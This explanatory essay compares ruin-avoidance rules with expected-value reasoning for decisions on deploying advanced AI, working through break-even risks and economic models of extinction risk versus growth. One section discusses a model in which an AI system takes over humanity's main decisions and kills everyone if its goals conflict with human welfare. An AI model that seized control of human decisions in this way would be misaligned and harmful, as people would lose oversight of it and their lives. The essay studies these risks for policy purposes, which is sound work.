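# When Avoiding Ruin and Maximising Expected Value Give Different Advice on AI Policy

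## What do the two ways of reasoning recommend, and when do they agree?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring very large benefits, but it could also cause an irreversible catastrophe. Governments and companies deciding whether to build or release it can reason in two ways. They can try to rule out any chance of such a catastrophe, or at least make the chance as small as possible. Or they can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The two methods often lead to the same choice. When they don't, people who agree on every fact and probability can still disagree about whether to proceed.

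In a simplified decision, a government can either proceed now with a powerful new AI system or hold back. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that proceeding carries a 10% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe and holding back carries a 2% chance. Holding back still carries some risk because pandemics and nuclear weapons remain. This is *background risk*, the risk of death or catastrophe that continues while advanced AI is not deployed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that standing still is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, although a growing economic literature treats it as if it were.

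The *expected value* of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* gives the example of a coin toss that pays you $10 on heads and costs you $1 on tails. The expected value of taking the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and the expected value of declining is 0, so you should take it if you value every dollar equally. No single toss pays $4.50, because the figure is a weighted average. The same calculation works for lives, happiness or anything else a decision-maker can put numbers on.

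*Ruin* is an outcome from which a person, group or civilisation can never recover, such as a gambler losing all the money they have to bet. Probability theorists call this an *absorbing state*, a state that a process can enter but never leave. Losing half the money is not absorbing, because the gambler could win it back. Human extinction is clearly an absorbing state. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models another candidate, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. An AI catastrophe, however severe, is not ruin if civilisation can rebuild afterwards.

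### Why Taleb and colleagues refuse to weigh ruin

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a good record with road safety and flood defences. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk theorist Taleb, the philosopher Read and colleagues argued that such analysis stops working when ruin is a possible outcome. They wanted to give the precautionary principle, a long-standing but loosely worded idea in environmental law, a basis in probability theory.

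They start by dividing harms into those that stay local and those that spread. A local harm is limited, so a mistake in estimating its probability does only limited damage. Past data help with the estimate, and people elsewhere can learn from the harm. A spreading harm can destroy the whole system, leaving nobody outside it to learn. Their principle applies only to harms that are both systemic and irreversible. For these, the burden of proof falls on the people who propose an action, who must show with near scientific certainty that it is safe.

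Crossing the road does not qualify as a risk of global ruin, because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. Nuclear power in small quantities does not qualify either, because engineers have studied its accidents closely and the effects, though sometimes terrible, stay regional. Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops do qualify, since modified plants can cross-breed with wild ones and spread with no way to recall them. This is the weakest part of their paper. Uncontrolled spread makes a harm hard to reverse, but the paper gives neither a probability that a hard-to-reverse change in crops would end the food supply nor a detailed mechanism by which it could. They omit these deliberately, because they think the question is whether global ruin is possible, and that we can answer it from theory about how harm spreads, without computing the odds.

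They measure a harm by the destruction it causes, added up over all the time that the destruction lasts. A flood that empties a town for ten years does a finite amount of harm, but extinction is permanent, so its total harm is infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, while the possible benefits are finite. They conclude that no benefit can justify any chance of ruin, however small.

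Taleb and colleagues also argue from repetition. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, survives, and accepts another on the same reasoning will eventually be ruined. They conclude that a decision-maker should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This excludes ordinary natural events, whose risk they put at practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Without some such exemption, their principle would forbid even trivial everyday actions.

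### Prohibition, least ruin and risk ceilings

People who say that AI policy should "avoid ruin" can mean any of at least three rules, and which one they choose matters as much as whether they worry about ruin at all.

In a 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues defend a prohibition rule, which rejects any option that carries a genuine risk of ruin, whatever its benefits. Some AI proposals are similar. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt supports a broad coalition that wants to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly backs it. The ban could be lifted, but the burden would be on developers to meet these conditions, much as in the 2014 paper.

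A *least-ruin rule* selects the option with the lowest total probability of ruin, counting the risks of waiting. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out a formal version to criticise it. This version gives every outcome two scores. On the first scale, a catastrophe scores −1 and everything else scores 0, so an option's expected score is minus its probability of catastrophe. The second scale records ordinary costs and benefits. The rule ranks options by their expected score on the first scale and uses the second only to break ties. Philosophers call this ordering lexical because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

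A *risk ceiling* is less restrictive. It rules out options whose risk of ruin exceeds a set level and allows a choice among the rest on other grounds, which may include expected value. Gan analyses proposals of this kind, which would cap the risk that an AI company may run each month.

In the example with risks of 10% and 2%, a strict prohibition rules out both options and leaves the government with no permitted choice. Under the least-ruin rule or a ceiling of 5%, the government holds back. A ceiling of 15% allows both options, so the government could proceed because the benefits are larger. Taleb and colleagues would respond to the deadlock under strict prohibition by telling the government to look for another option that carries no risk of ruin. That is sound advice when such an option exists. They tend to assume that refraining from a new technology is one, which may be reasonable for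 genetically modified crops but is harder to defend in a world that already has nuclear arsenals.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If each exposure carries an independent risk *r* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the figure that Taleb and colleagues use, the probability of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000, and above 99% after 50,000. Their claim about eventual ruin is correct if the risk per exposure stays the same and the exposures continue indefinitely.

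Both conditions are necessary, though. Suppose the risk is 1% the first time, a hundred times higher than in the case above, but halves with every exposure: 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. These risks sum to 2%, and the probability of ruin over an endless series is just under that. Endless exposure leaves some chance of permanent survival whenever the individual risks add up to a finite number and none of them is a certainty. A person could therefore accept a small first risk without being committed to an endless series of them, by setting a lifetime limit on total risk and refusing anything that would exceed it.

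For continuous risks, the useful quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard over a period sums to *H*, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which sums to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11%. If the hazard stayed at that level for five years, the probability would be about 45%, so even a low limit on the hazard rate needs an end date or has to fall over time.

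A series of ever more capable AI systems could follow either pattern. If each new system adds the same risk of ruin, the total risk approaches certainty. If the methods that made one system safe also work on the next, the risk from each system may shrink fast enough to keep the total small. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system, and how fast the hazard falls depends on how productive the research is. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard.

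A safe track record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Taleb and colleagues call it the Russian roulette fallacy to argue that an action is safe because it has not killed anyone so far. They are right when the risk is small. An activity with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin per trial will get through a hundred trials without incident 99% of the time, and an activity with no risk always will, so a hundred safe trials barely distinguish the two. They are much better evidence against a 10% risk, which would almost certainly have caused ruin by then.

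The fact that repeating a gamble makes ruin almost certain does not by itself refute expected value reasoning. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of ruin and a 90% chance of doubling the value of everything. After ten rounds the chance of survival is 35%, but a surviving world is worth 1,024 times what it was, so the expected value is about 357 times the starting value. After a hundred rounds the chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000, and the expected value is larger still. Someone who maximises expected value and believes in the doubling keeps playing. Many people reject the method for this reason. Others reject the doubling, since it is hard to see what could make a world 1,024 times as good as this one, let alone keep improving it at that rate.

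### Why infinite cost cannot rank two risky options

The argument from infinite cost has a flaw familiar from Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every finite consideration, so a rational person should bet on God. Hájek and Jackson explain that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. A 0.1 chance of the infinite reward therefore has the same expected value as a 0.9 chance, although anyone would prefer the 0.9. Betting on God only if you win a million-ticket lottery also has the same expected value as betting on God outright.

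The same reasoning applies to infinite losses. If ruin has a value of minus infinity, so does the expected value of any option that risks it, whether the risk is 10%, 2% or one in a billion. The government in the example therefore gets no advice, because by this reckoning its options are all equally and infinitely bad. The problem does not arise when one option carries no risk of ruin, which may be why it is easy to miss in a discussion of crops.

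One way to repair Pascal's Wager is to add the premise that people should maximise the probability of the infinite reward. The corresponding premise for ruin is the least-ruin rule, which is to minimise the probability of the infinite loss. So a person who starts from Taleb's premise that ruin is an infinite loss, and who accepts that waiting carries some real risk, cannot stay with prohibition. The least-ruin rule still gives survival absolute priority, and under it a 2% chance of ruin is better than a 10% chance.

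The claim that ruin is an infinite loss is doubtful. Stefánsson quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that we are "a finite species living on a finite planet", so there is a limit to how bad anything here can be. If a loss counts as infinite because it lasts for ever, then an improvement that lasts for ever should also count as infinite, contrary to the 2014 paper's claim that gains are "necessarily finite". The argument from repetition also undermines the claim of infinite loss, because a civilisation that faces a constant 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin every year can expect to last about 10,000 years, so its loss from dying today would be very large but finite.

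### Trouble for the least-ruin rule and for ceilings

Giving absolute priority to avoiding ruin can also mean giving up large benefits to avoid a tiny risk. Before the physics laboratory CERN first ran the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Courts dismissed lawsuits over the risk, and CERN's safety review noted that nature had already produced the same kinds of collision many times. Stefánsson thinks that CERN was right to go ahead, but also that nobody could be justifiably and completely certain that Rössler was wrong. If running the collider made extinction even slightly more likely than leaving it off, the least-ruin rule required CERN to abandon it, however large the scientific benefit.

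The natural response is to ignore risks below some very small threshold, which lawyers call *de minimis*. This makes the least-ruin rule similar to the risk ceiling, and Stefánsson argues that the same difficulty recurs at the new threshold. If one more dissenting professor moves the estimated risk from just below the threshold to just above it, the experiment goes from acceptable to forbidden, however large its benefits, although almost nothing has changed.

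Making the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk vague does not help much. A government would accept a tiny extra chance of extinction in return for a gain in national income if the extra chance were too small to turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one. But after enough of these trades, the total risk is plainly unacceptable, and the government should prefer where it started. Its preferences are then circular, because it preferred each step to the one before. If it instead refuses to choose whenever the answer is unclear, it ends up unable to act.

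These objections are fair, but they matter more in theory than in practice, as Stefánsson largely concedes. Regulators routinely use arbitrary lines, such as speed limits. When nobody can estimate the probabilities precisely, trying to calculate expected value may be futile, and a cruder rule may lead to better decisions. Stefánsson also allows that human extinction could be different in kind from even a near miss, in which case a sharp line between the two would not be arbitrary. The remaining objection is that a least-ruin rule treats a gap of eight percentage points between two options' probabilities of ruin the same as a gap of a billionth.

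### The gain ratio and the break-even risk

Expected value does depend on the size of the gap, as a short derivation shows. Let *p* be the risk of ruin if the government proceeds and *q* the risk if it holds back. Let the value of the future be 0 if ruin occurs, 1 if the government holds back and the world survives, and *R* if the government proceeds and the world survives. *R* is the *gain ratio*, so an *R* of 2 means that the future with the new AI system is twice as good as the future without it, given survival in both cases.

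The expected value of proceeding is then (1 − *p*) × *R*, and the expected value of holding back is 1 − *q*. Proceeding comes out ahead when

*R* > (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

With risks of 10% and 2%, the right-hand side is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. Expected value therefore favours taking the larger risk if the future with AI is more than about 9% better than the future without it. This low threshold is the main reason people who trust expected value can accept risks that others consider reckless.

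Solving the same inequality for the risk gives the *break-even risk*, the probability of catastrophe at which proceeding and holding back have equal expected value. It equals 1 − (1 − *q*)/*R*, or 1 − 1/*R* if holding back is riskless.

| Gain ratio *R* | Break-even risk if holding back is riskless | If holding back carries a 2% risk | If holding back carries a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 3% | 21% |
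| 1.1 | 9% | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The percentages in the table follow by elementary algebra from the values of *R* and *q* a person chooses, so they are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. Background risk matters a good deal when *R* is small and hardly at all when *R* is large.

In standard decision theory, the continuity axiom guarantees that a break-even risk exists. Hájek and Jackson illustrate the axiom with a dial that sets the odds in a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. As you turn it from certain success towards certain failure, you must reach a setting where you regard the gamble as exactly as good as the middle outcome. For the choice about AI, with a riskless alternative, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/*R*. Saying that ruin is infinitely bad means denying that any risk above zero can break even.

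The formula also applies to two well-known analogies for the choice. Taleb and colleagues compare the case for modified crops as a remedy for famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that developing superintelligence is not like Russian roulette but more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A roulette player can walk away, so *q* is zero. With one bullet in six chambers, *R* has to exceed 1.2, so maximising expected value means pulling the trigger if the prize would make the rest of your life more than 20% better. Most people recoil from that. For the patient, *q* is close to 1. If the disease kills nine patients in ten and the operation kills half, surgery is worthwhile even if life afterwards is only a little over a fifth as good as it would be after a natural recovery. The least-ruin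 rule also favours surgery. Whether AI is more like the roulette or the surgery depends on *q* and on whose ruin we consider. Bostrom considers people alive today, all of whom will die of something if nothing changes, while Taleb and colleagues consider the survival of the whole system.

Setting the value of ruin at zero is also a choice. Some catastrophes, such as permanent misery, might be worse than having no future. If such an outcome were as bad as the held-back future is good, the bar in the running example would rise from 1.09 to about 1.18.

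### When the two agree

Expected value and the least-ruin rule agree whenever the safer option is also at least as good if the world survives it. There is then nothing to trade. If holding back is safer and *R* is 1 or less, both recommend holding back, and if proceeding is safer and *R* is 1 or more, both recommend proceeding. They also agree when *R* is close enough to 1 that the difference in value cannot make up for the difference in risk. They part when proceeding is riskier and the future is much better if it comes off. (The mirror image is possible as well, with proceeding safer but a much worse future at the end of it.)

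How close to 1 is close enough depends on the two risks, as the table shows for four made-up pairs of them.

| Rule | Proceed 10%, hold back 0% | Proceed 10%, hold back 2% | Proceed 2%, hold back 10% | Proceed 0.5%, hold back 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Hold back | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Least ruin | Hold back | Hold back | Proceed | Hold back |
| Risk ceiling of 1% | Hold back | Neither | Neither | Both allowed |
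| Expected value, *R* = 1.05 | Hold back | Hold back | Proceed | Proceed |
| Expected value, *R* = 2 | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |

With an *R* of 1.05, expected value and least ruin give the same answer in three of the four columns. The exception is the column with the smallest gap between the risks, where an *R* just over 1.004 is enough to make them disagree. The two rules therefore disagree most easily when the options are almost equally safe, and in those cases following the least-ruin rule gives up the gain for very little extra safety. The more serious conflicts are in the first two columns of the bottom row, where the option with the large gain also has a substantially higher chance of ruin.

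Taleb's claim about infinite cost can also be expressed in this algebra. Let *V* be the value of the future if the government holds back and the world survives, and let *g* be the extra value from proceeding. Then *R* equals 1 + *g*/*V*. If *V* grows without limit while *g* stays fixed, *R* shrinks towards 1 and maximising expected value approaches the least-ruin rule. *V* need not be infinite for the break-even risk to be small. If *V* is a thousand times *g*, that risk is about 0.1%. The argument fails if *g* grows along with *V*, as it would if proceeding improved the whole future by a fixed proportion.

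Five assumptions most affect *R* or the risks. One is how value rises with abundance. *R* is a ratio of values, not incomes, so if a world a hundred times richer is only twice as good, the break-even risk is 50% instead of 99%. Under *bounded utility*, value approaches a maximum and never exceeds it, so *R* cannot pass a fixed limit however much wealth grows. Another assumption is the discount rate. *Pure time preference* gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. This reduces the weight of both the distant rewards of proceeding and the distant future that ruin would destroy, so *R* can rise or fall.

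Whose lives count also matters. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so the risk of holding back includes those people's ordinary deaths while they wait for better medicine. On an *impersonal view*, the lives of possible future people count as well, even if the choice decides whether they exist, so extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes. The finality of catastrophes affects *p* and *q* directly, because a disaster that allows recovery should not be assigned a value of zero. The last assumption is the expected size of the future. If a vast future lies ahead whichever option the government takes, reaching it some years earlier adds proportionally little value, and *R* stays near 1. *R* becomes enormous only if holding back would permanently close off most of that future.

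## How much extinction risk is great abundance worth?

Advanced AI could make people many times richer without making their lives many times better. Economists use *utility* to measure how good a life is at a given level of consumption (the goods and services a person uses in a year). Each extra dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before. How quickly these gains shrink largely determines the gain ratio *R* for an AI system whose main potential benefit is wealth, and therefore how much extinction risk is acceptable when maximising expected value.

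Economic models of AI risk mostly use a family of formulas called *constant-relative-risk-aversion* utility. A single number, γ (gamma), sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, that value falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. Economists call γ *relative risk aversion*, because a person with a high γ gains little from winning a bet on income and suffers a lot from losing it.

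A γ of 1 gives logarithmic (log) utility. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With any γ above 1, it does have a limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so endless doublings would together add only twice as much as the first.

### When to switch the system off

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) uses these formulas to work out when a society should stop using a productive but dangerous AI system. In the simpler of its two models, a planner who maximises everyone's expected utility chooses how many years, *T*, to run the system. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, from *c*₀ today to *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*). Each year also carries a risk δ of human extinction, so the chance of surviving the whole run is *e*^(−δ*T*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth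 and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. Extinction has a utility of zero.

The planner therefore wants to make *e*^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible, where *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c*. Running the system slightly longer puts a fraction δ of all that utility at risk and raises consumption by a fraction *g*. If *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar, the extra time is worthwhile as long as δ × *u*(*c*) is less than *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). Dividing both sides by δ × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives the point at which to stop:

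*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

The quantity *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of about $10 million that Americans implicitly place on the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today. The number of people and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gains and losses equally.

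Jones then tries a growth rate of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year. He calls the risk figures "completely made up", and chose the growth rate to be generous to AI. The ratio *g*/δ is 10, so the planner runs the system until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. Under log utility, *v* rises by only 0.7 each time consumption doubles, so it takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people are 55 times richer, and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, *v* rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the cumulative risk is 4%.

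Under log utility, a 55-fold increase in consumption raises utility only from 6 to 10, so *R* is about 1.67. The break-even risk for the whole run would be 40%. The planner stops at 33% because beyond that point the added extinction risk would outweigh the gain from further growth.

With 10% growth and a risk of 2% a year, *g*/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, *v*, is already higher than that, so the planner never turns the system on. This holds for any value of γ, because γ affects how fast *v* rises as people get richer, but not what *v* is today. At the same growth rate, the planner's decision changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year.

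| Extinction risk per year | Total risk accepted, γ = 1 | Total risk accepted, γ = 2 | Total risk accepted, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% over 140 years | 5% over 11 years | 3% over 6 years |
| 1% | 33% over 40 years | 4% over 4.5 years | 2% over 2.4 years |
| 1.5% | 10% over 7 years | 1% over 0.9 years | 0.7% over 0.5 years |
| 2% | None | None | None |

The rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the other two follow from his formula. In the log utility column, cutting the system's risk from 1% a year to 0.5% raises the total risk that the planner accepts from a third to a half, because the planner keeps the safer system running for a century longer. By the end, people consume more than a million times what they do now. Few people would want a safety improvement used like that, which is a good reason to be wary of log utility at such levels of wealth.

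The simple model is also too favourable to AI in one respect, because it assumes no growth once the system is off. Houlden's extension of Jones's model adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one case, this reduces the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner chooses not to use AI at all. The effect is modest when AI brings growth much faster than 10%.

### A single gamble for infinite wealth

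In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, rather than choosing how long to run it. Adoption carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case that economists call a singularity. The planner discounts future utility at an effective rate of 2% a year, half of which reflects ordinary mortality.

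If the alternative to AI carries no risk, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/*R*, where the gain ratio *R* is welfare with AI divided by welfare without it. Each of Jones's cutoffs can therefore be converted into a gain ratio.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% (*R* = 1.54) | 93% (*R* = 15) | 57% (*R* = 2.3) |
| 1.5 | 10% (*R* = 1.11) | 17% (*R* = 1.20) | 34% (*R* = 1.51) |
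| 2 | 4.9% (*R* = 1.05) | 7.1% (*R* = 1.08) | 29% (*R* = 1.41) |
| 3 | 1.9% (*R* = 1.02) | 2.6% (*R* = 1.03) | 26.5% (*R* = 1.36) |

Jones reports the rows for 1.01, 2 and 3. The row for 1.5, calculated with his formula, shows that risk tolerance falls gradually between 1 and 2.

Infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, utility can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would lift utility towards that limit anyway, and its average over the future, with later years weighted less, would be 6.5. A singularity that made consumption infinite would raise the average to 7, so the gain ratio is 7 divided by 6.5, or 1.08. Growth of 10% would raise the average to 6.83, which is most of the same gain.

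If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that many economists use values of γ above 1. An infinite gain makes the probabilities irrelevant, just as an infinite loss does in the argument from infinite loss.

### Why longer lives justify more risk

The last column of the table is very different from the others because it assumes that AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. Life expectancy then doubles from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%.

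Extra consumption adds little utility for people who are already rich, but a person who lives twice as long enjoys each additional year in full. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk. Mortality accounts for half of the formula's 2% effective discount rate, so halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%. A constant stream of utility is then worth 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times as much, which alone justifies a 25% risk. Faster growth adds the remaining four percentage points. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy similarly trades one risk of death for another.

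In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (slides, August 2025), Jones (2025) gives the intuition that a person dies either of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. That is reasonable for one person thinking only of their own survival, but less obviously so for a government. A planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the first is worse, and that agreeing with them could lower the cutoffs.

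*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a formal reason to separate the risk of individual death from the risk of extinction. It compares a selfish individual with a family line that continues through its children. The individual faces a yearly chance *m* of dying while others survive and a chance *M* of dying with everyone else, and discounts the future by roughly *m* + *M* because both outcomes are equally bad for them. If births exactly replace individual deaths in the family line, *m* cancels out and only *M* remains, because no birth can make up for extinction.

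This considerably weakens the last column of Jones's table. His welfare measure adds up the utility of everyone alive, and he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality means a larger population. If people who lived longer had correspondingly fewer children, the population would stay the same size and the longer lives would add nothing to the sum. The acceptable risk at a γ of 2 would go back to 4.9%. Jones answers part of this worry with a second example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. But that gain also comes from having more people alive at any time. The high cutoff would still hold for someone who values longer lives for the sake of the people living them, but not for someone who cares mainly about the continuation of humanity.

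### Much lower tolerance in a similar model

Bounded utility does not always give cutoffs of a few percent. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study an AI system that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that very fast growth is possible only if AI takes over the main decisions, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. In their model, growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and between 5% and 40% with one, but everyone dies immediately if the system's goals conflict with human welfare.

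In the preferred case, with a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% with log utility and falls to about 0.001% with a γ of 2. Jones's planner, also with a γ of 2, would accept 7.1% for infinite wealth. That is several thousand times higher, far too large a gap for differences in growth or discounting to explain.

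It comes from where each model places people today on the utility curve. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results match a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, this would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year. People this far above subsistence are already almost at the top of a bounded utility curve, so more wealth can barely raise their utility, while death would take away nearly the maximum possible utility. The table shows the value of a year of life that this implies and how the tolerated risk changes if *v* is 6 instead.

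| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts | Risk accepted in the same scenario if *v* is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

A value of 430 means that one year of life is worth about $17 million to someone consuming $40,000, and a value of 47,000 means nearly $2 billion. People pay far less than that to avoid ordinary dangers. Growiec and Prettner are right that the answer depends heavily on γ, but their very low tolerances come at least as much from the starting point. Jones's figures are the better guide because he fits *v* to an estimate of what people will pay.

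Growiec and Prettner also consider later catastrophes. In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything beyond that date has only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so accepting this is equivalent to accepting a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. No one following the least-ruin rule could accept it. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with consumption, the planner never builds the system.

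### Paying to lower the risk

A planner who would accept some risk in exchange for growth would still pay to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much, using log utility because it is the more favourable to gambling. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever. (This again assumes growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%.)

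Giving up seven-eighths of consumption permanently is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption growing at 30% a year increases eightfold in about seven years, so the effect is the same as delaying the boom by that long. The first years would be very hard, since people would live on an eighth of what they consume today. Unlike the tolerated risks, the share given up barely depends on the starting point, and with a *v* of 6 the planner would still give up 80%. Even when the risk of immediate extinction and the risk of extinction after 50 years are both only 1%, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year.

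These figures are for guaranteed safety, which no one can offer. Jones's 2025 slides allow for safety spending that achieves little. He runs 10 million simulations with a γ of 2, varying both the risk of extinction, between 0 and 2%, and how much of that risk spending can remove. The best level of spending averages 8% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. This version assumes that people care only about themselves, not future generations. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts the main conclusion but points out that Jones does not specify who would do the spending.

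Someone who maximises expected value and someone who wants to avoid ruin may disagree about whether to build the system, but both would spend far more than a token amount on safety if they thought it would reduce the risk of extinction.

### How firm are the assumptions?

The cutoffs depend first of all on γ, and the evidence on γ is unsettled. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they found an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. These values fall on both sides of the line between unbounded and bounded utility. They also found that the values economists use in models are systematically higher than the estimates.

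More estimates of the same kind might not help much, because they come from how people behave at the incomes they have. A formula that fits well between $20,000 and $200,000 a year could be badly wrong at $2 million, let alone at infinity. Growiec and Prettner also point out that their formula uses the same number for how willing a person is to move consumption from one year to another and how willing humanity should be to risk extinction. There is no particular reason for the two to match.

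The figure of 6 for *v* matters nearly as much. Economists typically estimate the value of a life from the compensation people demand for small risks, such as extra pay for dangerous jobs. The average worker might accept $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but that doesn't mean the same worker would accept $1 million for a 1 in 10 chance. At a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption is 7.1% if *v* is 6, 3.8% if *v* is 12, and 12.5% if *v* is 3.

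An average also leaves out large differences between people. Suppose everyone has the same utility curve, with a γ of 2. For someone with half the average American consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption, and 10% growth would justify starting to run the system at any risk below 4% a year. For someone with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and the limit is under 0.8% a year. Jones concludes that, in general, poor people have more reason to gamble on AI than rich people do. The people who will probably decide are rich, but Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies have unusually little aversion to existential risk. If so, their choices are a poor guide to what the average person would accept.

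Jones can set the value of death at zero because utility has no natural zero, and his estimate of *v* then fixes how much better than death life is today. He does assume that extinction is no worse than the loss of the lives in the calculation. Some people think it would also be bad in itself, because it would end everything that earlier generations built. If extinction were as far below zero as the future without AI is above it, the 4.9% cutoff for 10% growth would fall to 2.5%.

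### How close bounded utility comes to avoiding ruin

Bounded utility also rules out the endless doubling that leads an expected-value maximiser to almost certain ruin. With a γ of 2, a society whose utility is 6 can never get beyond 7. If it accepts only gambles on consumption that do not lower its expected utility, its total risk of extinction can never exceed 1 in 7, or about 14%, however many gambles it takes. With a γ of 3, the limit is 1 in 13.

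This works much like a lifetime limit on risk, and it follows from expected value reasoning alone. The limit depends on the benefit rather than being fixed in advance. It is lower for a smaller benefit and far higher when the benefit includes longer life.

A planner with bounded utility may still accept some risk of ruin. Suppose a system promises 10% growth, does nothing for health and carries a one-time 3% risk of extinction. A planner with a γ of 2 adopts it, despite an expected loss of 240 million lives in a world of eight billion people, while a planner with a γ of 3 refuses. A prohibition rule forbids the system in both cases, and would still forbid it at a risk of 0.3%, which both planners would accept.

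Raising the value of life narrows the gap but does not close it. If a year of life were worth 100 years of consumption, a planner with a γ of 3 would still accept a 1 in 600 chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth.

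## Does discounting the future make expected value more or less cautious?

When γ is 2, Jones's planner would accept an extinction risk of at most 7.1% in exchange for infinite wealth, assuming a discount rate of 2% a year. A higher discount rate reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy, which favours taking more risk, but it also reduces the value of AI's future gains. Which effect is larger depends on when the gains arrive.

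### Impatience and the chance of not being there

People discount future benefits for two different reasons. One is pure time preference, which means choosing a good year now over an equally good year in 2060 even if you were certain to be alive for both. The other is the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. If you have a 10% chance of dying before a holiday, you should value the booking about 10% less, however patient you are. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) defends discounting future utility for this kind of reason. Discounting of this second kind is an expected value calculation with the probability of survival written as a discount rate.

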